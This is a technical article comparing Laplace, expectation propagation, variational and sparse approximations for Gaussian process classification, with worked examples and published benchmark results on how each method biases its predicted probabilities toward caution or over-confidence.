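| σ_f | Peak | Exact mean | Laplace variance | Exact variance | Laplace probability | Exact probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.562 | 0.564 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.653 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 1.85 | 3.91 | 5.5 | 9.7 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| 20 | 2.84 | 15.9 | 44 | 146 | 0.664 | 0.978 |
| 100 | 3.73 | 79.8 | 669 | 3,634 | 0.557 | 0.995 |

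The Laplace approximation makes predictions too cautious because it understates the latent mean by a larger factor than the latent standard deviation. The prediction depends on the ratio μ\*/√(1 + σ\*²), which is therefore too small. At σ_f = 20, Laplace understates the mean by a factor of 5.6 and the standard deviation by a factor of 1.8. Overstated variance is not the cause, since the Laplace variance is never larger than the exact one in this table and is much smaller at large amplitudes.

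The exact probability rises steadily with the amplitude, but the Laplace probability reaches a maximum of 0.771 near σ_f = 3.8 and then falls. The equation for the peak explains the fall. With one positive label, the peak m satisfies

m = σ_f² φ(m)/Φ(m).

Because φ(m) shrinks like e^(−m²/2), even a small increase in m offsets a large increase in σ_f². Raising σ_f from 5 to 100 only doubles the peak, from 1.85 to 3.73. The curvature that the label contributes at the peak is about m²/σ_f², so the Laplace variance is about σ_f²/(1 + m²), and for large amplitudes

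p(y = 1) ≈ Φ(m√(1 + m²)/σ_f).

The numerator grows roughly with the logarithm of σ_f and the denominator with σ_f itself, so the probability returns to 0.5. In the exact posterior, the mean is about 0.80σ_f and the standard deviation about 0.60σ_f. The share of the posterior's mass near or below zero therefore shrinks toward zero, and the probability approaches 1.

This reverses the usual effect of the amplitude. With the Laplace approximation, raising σ_f to correct overly cautious predictions may make them more cautious.

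More labels don't necessarily make the Laplace approximation more accurate, because each label at a new input adds another latent value. With n labels at different inputs, the prior is an n-dimensional Gaussian, and the labels restrict it to roughly one of its 2ⁿ orthants, the regions in which every latent value has a given sign. Kuss and Rasmussen point out that most of the mass of a high-dimensional Gaussian lies in a thin shell away from its centre, so the peak becomes less typical of the distribution as the dimension grows. Restricting the distribution to one orthant leaves the peak near the centre but moves the mean out toward the mass.

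They demonstrated this with a 767-dimensional Gaussian that has variance 100 along the direction in which all coordinates are equal and variance 1 in every other direction. They then kept only the region where all coordinates are positive. The peak stays at zero, but the average of each coordinate is about 2.4. A single variable with the same prior variance, restricted to positive values, would average only 0.85. The averages are higher in the 767-dimensional case because the coordinates are slightly correlated, so requiring all of them to be positive pushes them further from zero together. Samples of any one coordinate still looked almost Gaussian, so a Gaussian can describe the individual latent values quite well if its centre is near their mean.

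### What Kuss and Rasmussen measured

Their first experiment, in 2005, used synthetic data with one input. Class 1 came from two normal distributions centred at −6 and 2, and class −1 from one centred at 0, all with a standard deviation of 0.8. They fitted the kernel by maximising Laplace's own estimate of the marginal likelihood, which should have favoured Laplace over EP. The two methods gave similar probabilities for positive inputs, but for negative inputs Laplace was unreasonably uncertain because its latent distribution overlapped zero too much. This difference fits the account above. The groups at 0 and 2 overlap, so labels of both classes occur close together, while the groups at −6 and 0 are 7.5 standard deviations apart.

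They then tried every combination of 21 amplitudes and 21 length-scales on the Ionosphere data, which had 34 inputs, 200 training cases and 151 test cases. EP's predictions carried as much information about the test labels as MCMC's, and Laplace's carried significantly less. The highest contour they drew for the information score was 0.55 bits for Laplace and 0.6 bits for the other two. When the amplitude σ_f was below about 1, however, Laplace and EP gave very similar results.

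Kuss and Rasmussen made the clearest comparison, using scanned handwritten threes and fives from the US Postal Service (USPS), 767 for training and 773 for testing. They used the same kernel for all methods, with σ_f about 28 and ℓ about 17, and drew 9,000 posterior samples by MCMC as the reference. EP's probabilities agreed very well with the reference on both training and test digits, while Laplace's were too close to 0.5. For one training digit, EP gave class 1 a probability below 0.1%, while Laplace gave it about 18%. Both methods used the same kernel and had this digit's label in their training data, so the gap comes entirely from the approximation, not from distance from the data.

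Finally, they ran ten-fold cross-validation on six data sets. The last column below shows the typical size of a latent mean, calculated as the length of the mean vector **m** that they reported divided by the square root of the number of training cases.

| Data set | Cases | Error (%), Laplace / EP | Information (bits), Laplace / EP | Typical latent mean, Laplace / EP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | 351 | 8.84 / 7.99 | 0.591 / 0.661 | 2.8 / 7.0 |
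| Wisconsin breast cancer | 683 | 3.21 / 3.21 | 0.804 / 0.805 | 2.5 / 3.4 |
| Pima diabetes | 768 | 22.77 / 22.63 | 0.252 / 0.253 | 1.1 / 1.8 |
| Crabs | 200 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 0.682 / 0.908 | 8.4 / 190 |
| Sonar | 208 | 15.36 / 13.85 | 0.439 / 0.537 | 2.0 / 1,146 |
| USPS 3 vs 5 | 1,540 | 2.27 / 2.21 | 0.849 / 0.902 | 4.4 / 591 |

On Crabs, where the task is to tell a crab's sex from its measurements, Laplace and EP both had a 2.0% error rate. Half of the crabs are male, so the scores are easy to convert into probabilities. The geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct sex was 0.80 for Laplace and 0.94 for EP. The support vector machine in the same comparison had the same error rate but a much worse score, only 0.047 bits, because it was almost certain of the wrong class for some test cases.

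The loss of information is large where EP's latent means are large. It is negligible on the Wisconsin and Pima data, where those means are small. The error rate is a poor guide to the size of the loss, since the methods differ little on Wisconsin despite its low error rate and a lot on Sonar despite its high one. These six comparisons mix the effect of the approximation with the effect of different kernel settings, because the amplitude and length-scale were set separately for each method using that method's estimate of the marginal likelihood. The fixed-kernel experiment on digits shows that the approximation alone can cause a large gap, but not how much of each difference in the table it accounts for.

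The error rates are so similar because the predicted class depends only on the sign of μ\*. If Laplace's **m** were a scaled-down copy of EP's, every μ\* would shrink by the same factor and keep its sign. Kuss and Rasmussen found a roughly linear relation of this kind between the two sets of means on the digits. They advised against using Laplace because of its inaccuracy, especially when the probabilities matter.

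Later work agrees with them on binary labels. *Skew Gaussian Processes for Classification* compares Laplace with the exact posterior instead of MCMC samples, in an example with one input. It also finds that Laplace's Gaussian sits at the posterior's peak and has its mass in the wrong place. *Bayesian Modeling with Gaussian Processes using the GPstuff Toolbox* (2012) ranks MCMC as the most accurate for classification, followed by EP and then Laplace, and ranks their speed in the reverse order. Laplace may be only modestly faster than EP, though, since both took a few minutes for several hundred cases in Kuss and Rasmussen's implementation.

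### When Laplace is good enough

At a small amplitude of σ_f = 0.5, the Laplace and exact probabilities in the table for one label differ by only 0.002. Kuss and Rasmussen suggest that this may be because, when the prior is narrow, a label only reduces the weight of the latent values that make it unlikely, without cutting them off, which leaves the posterior nearly symmetric.

The Laplace approximation is also more accurate when labels are noisy, even at a larger amplitude. With σ_f = 5 again and ten positive labels at one input, the exact probability of another positive label there is 0.990. Laplace gives 0.910, which makes a negative label about nine times as likely. Only the prior limits the latent value from above in this case, so the exact posterior has a long upper tail, and its mean is at 4.98 while its peak is at 2.69. If eight of the labels are positive and two are negative, the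 exact probability is 0.787 and Laplace gives 0.777. Labels of both classes limit the latent value from above and below, so the peak and the mean are close together.

The same reasoning suggests why Laplace does well in some other Gaussian process models. For example, a count of seven events rules out both very low and very high event rates. *Bayesian Modeling with Gaussian Processes using the GPstuff Toolbox* reports that Laplace and EP work practically as well as MCMC with Poisson counts. *Laplace approximation for logistic Gaussian process density estimation and regression* (2012) reports that Laplace performs almost as well as MCMC for density estimation. Laplace's accuracy in these models doesn't extend to binary classification.

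*Laplace and skew-Laplace approximations for Dirichlet process mixture posterior density* (2026) cites recent proofs that the Laplace approximation can be accurate in high dimensions, under suitable conditions on the number of observations and the number of unknowns, but notes that these results are mainly asymptotic. In a Gaussian process classifier with distinct inputs, the number of unknowns grows with the number of observations. A smooth kernel correlates neighbouring latent values so strongly that the effective number of unknowns may be much smaller, so the theory could apply to some problems. With a finite data set, however, the approximation's accuracy depends on the shape of the posterior, and *Skew-symmetric approximations of posterior distributions* (2024) observes that posteriors are often skewed enough to affect the accuracy of Gaussian approximations. One remedy is to multiply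 Laplace's Gaussian by a function that makes it skewed. The 2026 paper applies that correction to mixture models, not to Gaussian process classifiers.

### The scikit-learn example

*Probabilistic predictions with Gaussian process classification (GPC)*, an example in the documentation of the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, draws 100 inputs uniformly between 0 and 5. It labels each one by whether it exceeds 2.5, so the labels contain no noise, and trains on the first 50. The example compares two squared-exponential kernels, one with σ_f and ℓ both fixed at 1 and one with both fitted by maximising the marginal likelihood.

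Fitting raises the log marginal likelihood from −17.598 to −3.875, and accuracy is 100% with either kernel. But the log loss (natural log) worsens from 0.214 to 0.319, which means the geometric mean probability of the correct class falls from 0.81 to 0.73. The developers explain that the fitted model's probabilities change steeply at the class boundary, as they should, but are close to 0.5 far from it. They attribute these overly cautious probabilities to the Laplace approximation.

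Their text describes the log loss as a result on test data, but the code computes it on the 50 training cases. A rise in test loss could have been a sign that the fitted kernel had overfitted, but overfitting should lower the loss on the training data, and here it rose.

A short calculation can check whether Laplace is really responsible. For exact inference, with any kernel and link function,

ln p(D) = E[Σ ln p(yᵢ | fᵢ)] − KL,

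where E is the average over the posterior and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior, which is never negative. The average of a logarithm is also never greater than the logarithm of the average. Together these facts give a limit on the training loss:

average log loss on the training labels ≤ −ln p(D)/n.

With the initial kernel the limit is 17.598/50 = 0.352, and the reported loss of 0.214 is below it. With the fitted kernel the limit is 3.875/50 = 0.078, but the reported loss is 0.319, four times as high. Exact inference could not produce both that limit and that loss. The value of −3.875 is itself a Laplace estimate, but it would have to be about 12 units too high to explain the discrepancy, because a loss of 0.319 requires a true log marginal likelihood of −15.95 or lower. In Kuss and Rasmussen's experiments on the Ionosphere and digit data, the highest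 Laplace estimates were lower than the highest MCMC estimates.

The developers are therefore right about the fitted kernel. If −3.875 is roughly correct, exact inference with that kernel would give the training labels a geometric mean probability of at least 0.92. Distance from the data can't explain the values near 0.5 either, because each of these cases is in the training set with its own label. Noise-free labels favour a large amplitude, and at large amplitudes Laplace's probabilities fall back towards 0.5. But this doesn't explain the initial kernel, whose geometric mean of 0.81 is also low for noise-free labels. With σ_f = 1 and a logistic link, a latent value two prior standard deviations from zero gives a probability of only 0.88. Much of the initial kernel's caution comes from the prior, and a better approximation would remove little of it.

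The example also doesn't show how well either kernel predicts new data, because it doesn't compute the loss on the other 50 cases. That loss would probably be similar, since those cases come from the same range as the training inputs.

Scikit-learn's classifier still uses the Laplace approximation and supports only the logistic link, according to its reference page, *GaussianProcessClassifier*. The June release notes, *Version 1.9* (2026), and the November development notes, *Version 1.10* (2026), list no change to the classifier's inference.

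scikit-learn's default kernel can produce probabilities near 0.5 for a different reason. According to the reference page, the software optimises the kernel's parameters during fitting, but if the user supplies no kernel, the code fixes both σ_f and ℓ at 1. Version 1.9 corrected the equivalent behaviour for regression only. On data with many input variables, a length-scale of 1 can isolate most cases, whatever the approximation. Since version 1.7, the classifier has had a method, latent_mean_and_variance, that returns μ\* and σ\*² for any input in a two-class problem. If a probability is close to 0.5, users can tell from these values whether the latent mean is close to zero or the variance is large compared with it.

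## Do expectation propagation and variational methods err in the same direction?

In general they don't. Expectation propagation (EP) stays close to the exact posterior, and its errors usually make predictions slightly too cautious, while variational methods tend to make them over-confident.

### EP, one label at a time

EP replaces each label's factor Φ(yᵢfᵢ) with a Gaussian factor of its own, a site. The prior times all the sites is a Gaussian with mean **m** and covariance A. Kuss and Rasmussen set out the updates for the probit link, which go through the labels in turn:

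1. Divide site i out of the current approximation. The Gaussian that remains for fᵢ is the cavity distribution, which contains what the prior and the other labels imply about fᵢ. If the site has mean tᵢ and variance sᵢ², the cavity's variance v and mean c follow from 1/v = 1/Aᵢᵢ − 1/sᵢ² and c/v = mᵢ/Aᵢᵢ − tᵢ/sᵢ².
2. Multiply the cavity by the true factor Φ(yᵢfᵢ) and find the mean and variance of the product. With z = yᵢc/√(1 + v) and h = φ(z)/Φ(z), the mean is c + yᵢvh/√(1 + v) and the variance is v − v²h(z + h)/(1 + v).
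3. Choose a new site so that cavity times site has exactly this mean and variance.
4. Recompute **m** and A, and go on to the next label.

The sweeps continue until the sites stop changing. Nobody in these comparisons could prove that EP always converges, but neither Kuss and Rasmussen nor Nickisch and Rasmussen ever saw it fail to converge on this model.

With a single positive label there are no other sites, so the cavity is the prior and expectation propagation converges in one update. For σ_f = 5, the cavity has mean 0 and variance 25, which gives h = 0.80, a posterior mean of 3.91 and a variance of 9.7. This mean and variance match those of the true posterior. The site is equivalent to a measurement of 6.4 with noise variance 15.8, whereas Laplace's treatment of the same label is equivalent to a measurement of 2.4 with noise variance 7.0.

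For σ_f = 1, 5 and 20, EP's predictive probabilities at the labelled input are 0.668, 0.884 and 0.906, compared with exact values of 0.667, 0.911 and 0.978. EP matches the exact posterior's mean and variance, so the shortfall at the two larger amplitudes comes entirely from the Gaussian's shape. The exact posterior drops steeply towards zero and has a long upper tail, but a Gaussian is symmetric, so at σ_f = 5 it puts 10% of its mass below zero, compared with 6% for the exact posterior. As σ_f grows further, EP's probability levels off at 0.907, while the exact probability approaches 1.

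This caution is mostly confined to the labelled input. One length-scale away, again with σ_f = 5, EP gives 0.700 and the exact value is 0.698. Much of the uncertainty there comes from how the function changes between the two inputs, which is Gaussian under the prior.

### What more labels do to the error

With more than one label, EP's moments are no longer exact, because each cavity depends on the Gaussian sites of the other labels. In a hard case, with ten positive labels at one input and σ_f = 5, EP's mean matches the exact posterior mean of 5.0, but its variance is 4.3 instead of 7.8. EP's predicted probability is still close to the exact value, at 0.986 compared with 0.990.

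Labels are usually at different inputs, and the marginal distributions then tend to become more Gaussian. For any one coordinate of Kuss and Rasmussen's 767-dimensional truncated Gaussian, the constraints on the other 766 push the component that all coordinates share up to about 2.4. Each coordinate adds an independent part with variance 1, so its own constraint changes the distribution little, because a Gaussian with mean 2.4 and variance 1 has less than 1% of its mass below zero. A Gaussian matched to the final marginal has about 0.7% of its mass below zero, compared with 9% for a Gaussian matched to a single truncated variable.

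EP also assumes that each label contributes a Gaussian factor that depends only on that label's latent value. Nickisch and Rasmussen know of no work that measures the error this causes. But when they matched the moments numerically for two positively correlated latent values with prior variance 7 and covariance 6, they found that an exact match would need a small cross term of −0.017, compared with diagonal entries of 0.142.

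### Why minimising the reverse divergence narrows the Gaussian

For a Gaussian Q and the exact posterior P, the lower bound that variational inference maximises equals

ln p(D) − KL(Q‖P), where KL(Q‖P) = ∫ Q(**f**) ln[Q(**f**)/P(**f**)] d**f**,

so raising the bound means lowering the divergence. Nickisch and Rasmussen call the version with an unrestricted Gaussian the KL method. The average inside the divergence is over Q, and this decides the direction of the error. Wherever Q has mass and P has almost none, the logarithm is large and the divergence rises steeply. Where P has mass and Q has little, the integrand is small. The best Q therefore keeps clear of the regions that the labels rule out, at the price of missing part of the long tail on the other side. Its variance comes out too small, and its mean tends to lie too far from zero.

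The conditions for the optimum resemble Laplace's. Laplace uses the gradient and curvature of the log likelihood at the peak, and the KL method uses their averages over Q:

**m** = K E[**g**], A = (K⁻¹ + E[W])⁻¹.

Solving these equations for one positive label and σ_f = 5 lets us compare the KL method with the others. The fourth row shows a variational method that needs less computation, and the next paragraphs explain it.

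| Method | Latent mean | Latent variance | Probability at the labelled input | Probability one length-scale away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 3.91 | 9.7 | 0.911 | 0.698 |
| EP | 3.91 | 9.7 | 0.884 | 0.700 |
| KL | 3.90 | 6.6 | 0.922 | 0.705 |
| Probit bound | 1.85 | 0.96 | 0.907 | 0.607 |
| Laplace | 1.85 | 5.5 | 0.767 | 0.602 |

The KL method errs upwards in both places, but only slightly. At σ_f = 20 its mean is 16.7 (exact 15.9) and its variance is 56 (exact 146). Its probability at the labelled input is 0.987, which is closer to the exact 0.978 than EP's 0.906. So for an isolated label with a large amplitude, the KL method can predict better than EP, even though EP's moments are exact and the KL variance is far too small.

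The variant that needs less computation puts a separate lower bound on each label's factor. The logarithm of each bound is quadratic in fᵢ, so the resulting posterior is Gaussian, with only one number per label to tune. Gibbs and MacKay introduced the method for the logistic link in 2000, and Nickisch and Rasmussen extended it to the probit.

The variance is so small because a bound has to hold for every latent value, including values that contradict the label. ln Φ(f) falls like −f²/2 on the negative side, so a quadratic beneath it must curve at least that strongly everywhere. Each label then counts as a measurement with noise variance 1, no matter how well the model already predicts it, so the latent variance at a training input cannot stay above 1.

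The logistic bound is less rigid. Its curvature is tanh(ς/2)/(2ς), where ς is the size of the latent value at which the bound touches the curve. This curvature falls only in proportion to 1/ς, while the logistic's own curvature falls exponentially. At a latent value of 5, the bound treats the label as a measurement with noise variance 10, while the true curvature corresponds to a variance of 150. At 10, the variances are 20 and about 22,000.

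With the probit bound, the optimal mean is the posterior's peak, as in Laplace's method. For one label, the effects of the small mean and small variance on the predicted probability nearly cancel at the labelled input, which explains the accurate 0.907 in the table. One length-scale away, the prior supplies most of the variance, so the effects don't cancel and the method is almost as cautious as Laplace's. With ten positive labels at one input, the latent variance drops to 0.1 and the probability of a positive label rises to 0.995, so a negative label gets half the probability it should.

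### What Nickisch and Rasmussen measured

For the USPS threes and fives, the 2008 comparison used a logistic link with σ_f of about 70 and ℓ of about 9.5, the values that maximise EP's estimate of the marginal likelihood. The posterior at these settings is far from Gaussian. EP's latent means, standard deviations and probabilities agreed almost perfectly with MCMC on both training and test digits. The KL method slightly overstated the means and understated the variances, and its probabilities were slightly over-confident. The logistic bound made the same errors, but they were larger. Laplace's probabilities were again far too close to 0.5.

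When they lowered σ_f to about 1.6 and raised ℓ to about 20, the posterior became nearly Gaussian and these four methods agreed. A fifth method, which drops the correlations between latent values and fits each value separately, still understated both means and variances, because the correlations carry information from one input to another. It did well only when the length-scale was so short that the prior had few correlations.

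In the two-case example with σ_f = 4.48 and ℓ = 2.7 (regime 2 in the earlier table), the best possible Gaussian has a divergence of 0.118 from the exact posterior. EP's divergence is also 0.118, compared with 0.161 for the KL method, 0.557 for Laplace and 3.546 for the bound-based method.

Nickisch and Rasmussen then ran 96 trials, one for each combination of six data sets, two link functions and eight kernels. In each trial, they tested seven methods with 256 pairs of kernel parameters and recorded each method's highest information score. Laplace scored below the median of the seven methods in 54 trials, the factorised method in 48 and the bound-based method in 15. EP and the KL method never scored below it. Because each method's parameters were chosen by test score, the results show what the method can achieve but give little indication of what it will achieve after an ordinary fit. The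 median is also a lenient standard, because one of the seven methods treated the labels as real numbers and fell below the median in every trial.

Predictions that were over-confident relative to the exact posterior did not necessarily score worse on real labels. On the digits, the KL method's best information score was 0.01 bits above EP's. Error rates were even less useful for distinguishing the methods. At one setting, Laplace misclassified only 16 of the 773 test digits, but its information score was 0.25 bits, compared with EP's best score of above 0.8.

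The methods did differ in running time. On average, the factorised method took 4 times as long as Laplace, the bound 8 times, EP 10 times, the KL method 150 times and MCMC over 500 times. Nickisch and Rasmussen warn that these ratios depend on their Matlab code and stopping rules. They recommended EP unless computing time is very limited. They judged the KL method too slow to compete, which is now the most outdated part of their verdict.

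### Sparse variational classifiers

All of these methods need time proportional to n³, which rules out large data sets. Hensman, Matthews and Ghahramani (2014), in *Scalable Variational Gaussian Process Classification*, summarised the function by its values **u** at a small set of m inducing inputs. They fitted a Gaussian q(**u**) and let the prior fill in the rest of the function given **u**. The bound they maximise is

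Σ E[ln p(yᵢ | fᵢ)] − KL(q(**u**)‖p(**u**)).

The first term is a sum over cases, so the optimiser can use small batches, and the number of operations in the matrix algebra falls to order m³. If the inducing inputs coincide with the training inputs, the method reduces exactly to the KL method and has the same narrow variances and slight over-confidence.

Using fewer inducing inputs adds a second error that can be in the opposite direction. At points far from every inducing input, the latent variance returns to σ_f² and the predicted probability to 0.5, even if many labelled cases are nearby. On the benchmark set ringnorm, the sparse method had a median held-out log loss of 0.41 with eight inducing inputs, compared with 0.21 for the full KL method. Increasing the number of inducing inputs to 3% of the data reduced the sparse method's loss to 0.15.

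Hensman and colleagues compared log losses on nine such benchmarks. The full KL method and full EP had overlapping intervals on all of them, with EP equal or slightly ahead on eight. The clear failures came from a sparse mean-field method, which assumes that the latent values with their noise added are independent in the posterior. Five of its eighteen log losses were so high that the table lists them only as "Large", which happens when a classifier is almost certain of a wrong label. On another data set, its error rates were much better than its log losses, so the problem was in the probabilities. They also tried another bound but abandoned it as ineffective. With inducing inputs at the data, its optimum is a Gaussian at the posterior's peak with covariance (K⁻¹ + I)⁻¹, the same Gaussian that the probit bound gives.

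The approach has become a standard choice for large problems. Hensman and colleagues used it with 200 inducing inputs to separate odd from even handwritten digits. They trained on 60,000 digits and reached 97.8% accuracy with a log loss of 0.069. A decade later, *RAVEN* (2025), a paper on ranking and validating candidate exoplanets, uses the same approximation for its Gaussian process classifier.

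### Pólya-Gamma augmentation

A different route to speed rewrites the logistic link. For each label one adds a hidden positive variable ω with a Pólya-Gamma distribution, chosen so that

1/(1 + e^(−z)) = ½ ∫ exp(z/2 − ωz²/2) p(ω) dω, with z = yf.

Given the Pólya-Gamma variable ω, the label acts as a Gaussian measurement of f with precision ω, so the posterior over f has a closed form. Alternating between sampling f and sampling ω gives an MCMC method that converges to the exact posterior. In *Efficient Gaussian Process Classification Using Pólya-Gamma Data Augmentation*, Wenzel, Galy-Fajou and colleagues (2018) instead fitted independent distributions to f and ω, and used inducing inputs. Each update sets the expected ω to tanh(c/2)/(2c), where c² is the current average of f².

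This expression is the curvature of the logistic bound, and Wenzel and colleagues prove that the two methods maximise the same objective. The augmentation makes inference with the 2000 bound faster and explains where the bound comes from, but doesn't make it tighter. For the same Gaussian q(f), the augmented bound is lower than the KL method's by the average of KL(q(ω)‖p(ω | f, y)), because it treats ω as independent of f.

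*Conditionally conjugate mean-field variational Bayes for logistic models* (2017) establishes the same equivalence for ordinary logistic regression and notes that the resulting covariance is known to understate variability. *On Expectation Propagation and the Probabilistic Editor in some simple mixture problems* (2026) describes a related effect in mixture models, where variational intervals are unrealistically narrow because the covariance tends towards what it would be if the hidden variables had been observed. *Optimal and computationally tractable lower bounds for logistic log-likelihoods* (2024) is part of the effort to find better bounds.

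The effect on the predicted probabilities depends on the labels. With a logistic link, σ_f = 5 and a prediction at the labelled input, the method gives 0.846 after one positive label, and the exact answer is 0.850. After ten positive labels, it gives 0.985 against an exact 0.977, and its latent variance is 0.9 where the exact posterior has 7.5. The over-confidence appears as agreeing labels accumulate, because the method reduces the variance too much for each one.

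Wenzel and colleagues compared their approximation with the sampler on the Diabetes data and found very close agreement in means, variances and probabilities. But this is a noisy problem with a 23% error rate, and on the Pima diabetes data even Laplace scored practically the same as EP. The comparison is therefore little evidence of how the approximation behaves on clean labels, where the methods differ.

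Their larger comparison seems to contradict the theory. On most data sets their method had a lower test log loss than both the sparse variational classifier and a sparse form of EP, at similar error rates, and they concluded that its competitors were the over-confident ones. Some of the figures don't support this. On Higgs, with 11 million cases, the sparse variational classifier had a log loss of 0.69 and an error rate of 45%. A constant forecast of 0.5 has a log loss of 0.693, so this classifier had hardly learned anything and can't have been badly over-confident. On Electricity the new method had a log loss of 0.31 and an error rate of 24%. The lowest log loss possible for a perfectly calibrated classifier with that error rate is 0.33, though the standard deviation of 0.17 may account for the difference. Optimisation probably explains more of these results than the direction of the approximation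 error.

With 100 inducing inputs each, sparse EP and sparse variational inference had log losses within 0.02 of each other on most of the data sets, and both scored 0.53 on Electricity. At that level of sparsity, the choice between matching moments and minimising the reverse divergence made little difference to log loss.

### Counting unfinished computation as uncertainty

Tatzel and colleagues (2023) designed a method for classification whose latent variance includes the error from unfinished computation. They start from Laplace's Newton steps and write each one as a regression problem, with pseudo-measurements **f** + W⁻¹**g** and noise variances W⁻¹. An iterative solver handles that problem and may stop early. After j iterations the latent covariance is

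k(x, x′) − **k**(x)ᵀ C_j **k**(x′),

where C_j is a rank-j stand-in for (K + W⁻¹)⁻¹. The first iterations explain away only part of the prior variance, and further ones can only reduce what is left. Stopping early therefore leaves a larger latent variance, which accounts for the error of the incomplete solve.

It doesn't account for Laplace's own error. If the solver runs to the end, it returns Laplace's Gaussian, whose mean is too close to zero. Any extra variance from stopping early pulls the probabilities further towards 0.5, so the two errors may add up. *Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes* (2024) extends this line of work to larger datasets and reports avoiding the over-confidence and oversmoothing often seen with inducing points, but it covers only regression with Gaussian noise and leaves classification to future work.

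### From the latent Gaussian to a probability

The last step, averaging the link function over the latent Gaussian, is exact for the probit link. The logistic has no closed form, but it has the same slope at zero as Φ(f√(π/8)), and carrying that substitution through the average gives

p(y\* = 1) ≈ 1/(1 + e^(−κ)), κ = μ\*/√(1 + πσ\*²/8).

For a latent mean of 2 and variance of 4, the formula gives 0.777 and numerical integration gives 0.775. Ignoring the variance would give 0.881. In two-class problems, this last step seldom makes the probabilities too cautious or too confident.

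With more than two classes, each class has its own latent value. The usual softmax function (exponentiate each value, then divide by the sum) cannot be averaged exactly over these values, so most methods estimate the average by sampling. *Multi-Class Gaussian Process Classification Made Conjugate* (2019) extended the Pólya-Gamma approach to several classes by adding two more kinds of hidden variable. This gives closed-form updates in training, but predictions still require sampling. *Scalable Gaussian process inference via neural feature maps* (2026) also samples from the latent posterior to get its class probabilities.

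Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025), in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, replace the exponential in the softmax with Φ or the logistic. The class probabilities are then approximately

p(class c) ≈ q_c / Σ q_j, with q_c = Φ(μ_c/√(1 + σ_c²)),

or the corresponding logistic expression. Suppose three classes have latent means 1, 0 and −1. With no variance the probabilities are 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11, and with a variance of 3 for each they are 0.46, 0.33 and 0.21, so latent variance evens out the probabilities just as it does with two classes.

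For Φ, each q_c is exact, and the only error comes from dividing the averages instead of averaging the quotients. This error disappears if the sum over classes is constant. Mucsányi and colleagues bound the error by a term that shrinks as the variance of that sum shrinks. For the logistic, the bound also includes a constant from the π/8 step, which does not grow with the number of classes. The formula uses the variances of the classes' latent values but ignores the correlations between them.

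They tested it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using neural networks with a Laplace approximation on the last layer. With Φ, the ECE was essentially the same for the closed form (0.0114) and 1,000 samples (0.0118). With the logistic, the closed form had an ECE of 0.0101 and the samples 0.0153. Sampling gives unbiased estimates of the model's predictions, so the closed form can't haveoutperformed it by computing those predictions more accurately. The closed form's small error must have happened to offset some of the model's own miscalibration.

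The table lists the direction of each method's error relative to the exact posterior of the same model.

| Method | Direction of error | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace | Too cautious | Large amplitude and clean labels; negligible with a small amplitude or noisy labels |
| EP | Close to exact, slightly cautious | Visible mainly at isolated labels with a large amplitude |
| KL method (full Gaussian) | Slightly over-confident | Skewed posterior; none when the posterior is nearly Gaussian |
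| Logistic bound, Pólya-Gamma | Over-confident | Many agreeing labels; close to exact on noisy data |
| Probit bound | Mixed | Over-confident where agreeing labels pile up, too cautious a length-scale away from a single label |
| Sparse mean-field | Often strongly over-confident | Seen on several benchmarks, at ordinary error rates |
| Sparse variational | As the KL method, or too cautious | Too cautious far from the inducing inputs if there are too few of them |
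| Computation-aware Laplace | Usually more cautious than Laplace | Solver stopped early; equal to Laplace if it finishes |
| π/8 formula for the logistic | Very small | Two classes, moderate latent variance |

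## How does fitting the kernel's parameters set the level of confidence?

Most comparisons so far held the amplitude σ_f and the length-scale ℓ fixed. In practice, software fits them to the training labels, usually by maximising the marginal likelihood, and their values can affect the predicted probabilities more than the inference method does. In the one-label example, raising σ_f from 1 to 5 changed the exact probability by 0.24, whereas switching from Laplace to exact inference at σ_f = 5 changed the predicted probability by 0.14.

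### What the marginal likelihood measures

The marginal likelihood splits into one prediction per label:

p(D) = p(y₁) p(y₂ | y₁) p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) ⋯ p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Each factor of p(D) is the probability the model gives to a label given the earlier labels, so −ln p(D) is the total log loss from predicting the training labels one at a time. The total is the same for every ordering of the labels. For the 767 training digits of the USPS task, the highest contour that Kuss and Rasmussen drew for the log marginal likelihood was −92, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 0.89 per label. Giving every label a probability of 0.5 would result in −532.

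A kernel with a high marginal likelihood has therefore predicted the training labels well, as measured by a score that heavily penalizes confident mistakes. But that score includes early predictions made from very few labels, so the kernel parameters that maximize it may not give the best predictions once all the labels are used.

An example with ten labels at the same input shows how fitting sets the amplitude. The table gives the exact marginal likelihood of one order of the labels, using a probit link.

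| σ_f | All ten positive | Eight positive, two negative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.0020 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.0006 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 0.0002 |

When two of ten labels at the same input differ from the rest, the marginal likelihood is highest near an amplitude of σ_f = 0.75 and falls steadily beyond it, because a large amplitude makes disagreement at one input very unlikely. When all ten are positive, the marginal likelihood has no maximum and rises towards 1/2 as the amplitude grows, so the fitted model becomes extremely confident on modest evidence. At σ_f = 20, it gives an eleventh label a 0.2% chance of being negative, compared with 8.3% at σ_f = 1.

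### A plateau and a ridge

A very large fitted amplitude σ_f does limited harm, because the exact model barely changes once σ_f is large. With a probit link, the amplitude affects the correlations between labels only through the factor σ_f²/(1 + σ_f²), which is 0.96 at σ_f = 5 and cannot exceed 1. As the factor approaches 1, the labels become the signs of the latent function, and the model has no noise left to explain disagreement between them.

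The plateau begins at a larger amplitude when the inputs are closer together relative to the length-scale, so a longer length-scale also raises the amplitude at which it begins. For two inputs half a length-scale apart, the prior probability that their labels differ is 17.7% at σ_f = 5 and approaches 15.6% as σ_f grows. For two inputs a twentieth of a length-scale apart, it is 9.0% at σ_f = 5 and 2.8% at σ_f = 20, and it approaches 1.6%.

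Below the plateau, the marginal likelihood has a ridge along which σ_f and ℓ increase together. Doubling both leaves σ_f/ℓ unchanged, so the function's typical slope stays the same. Doubling also widens the prior on the function's overall level, but if the data determine that level well, this lowers the log marginal likelihood by only about ln 2, or 0.7. The function also becomes straighter, because its typical curvature is proportional to σ_f/ℓ². Far along the ridge, the model is close to a linear classifier, and the marginal likelihood stays high only if a linear boundary suits the data.

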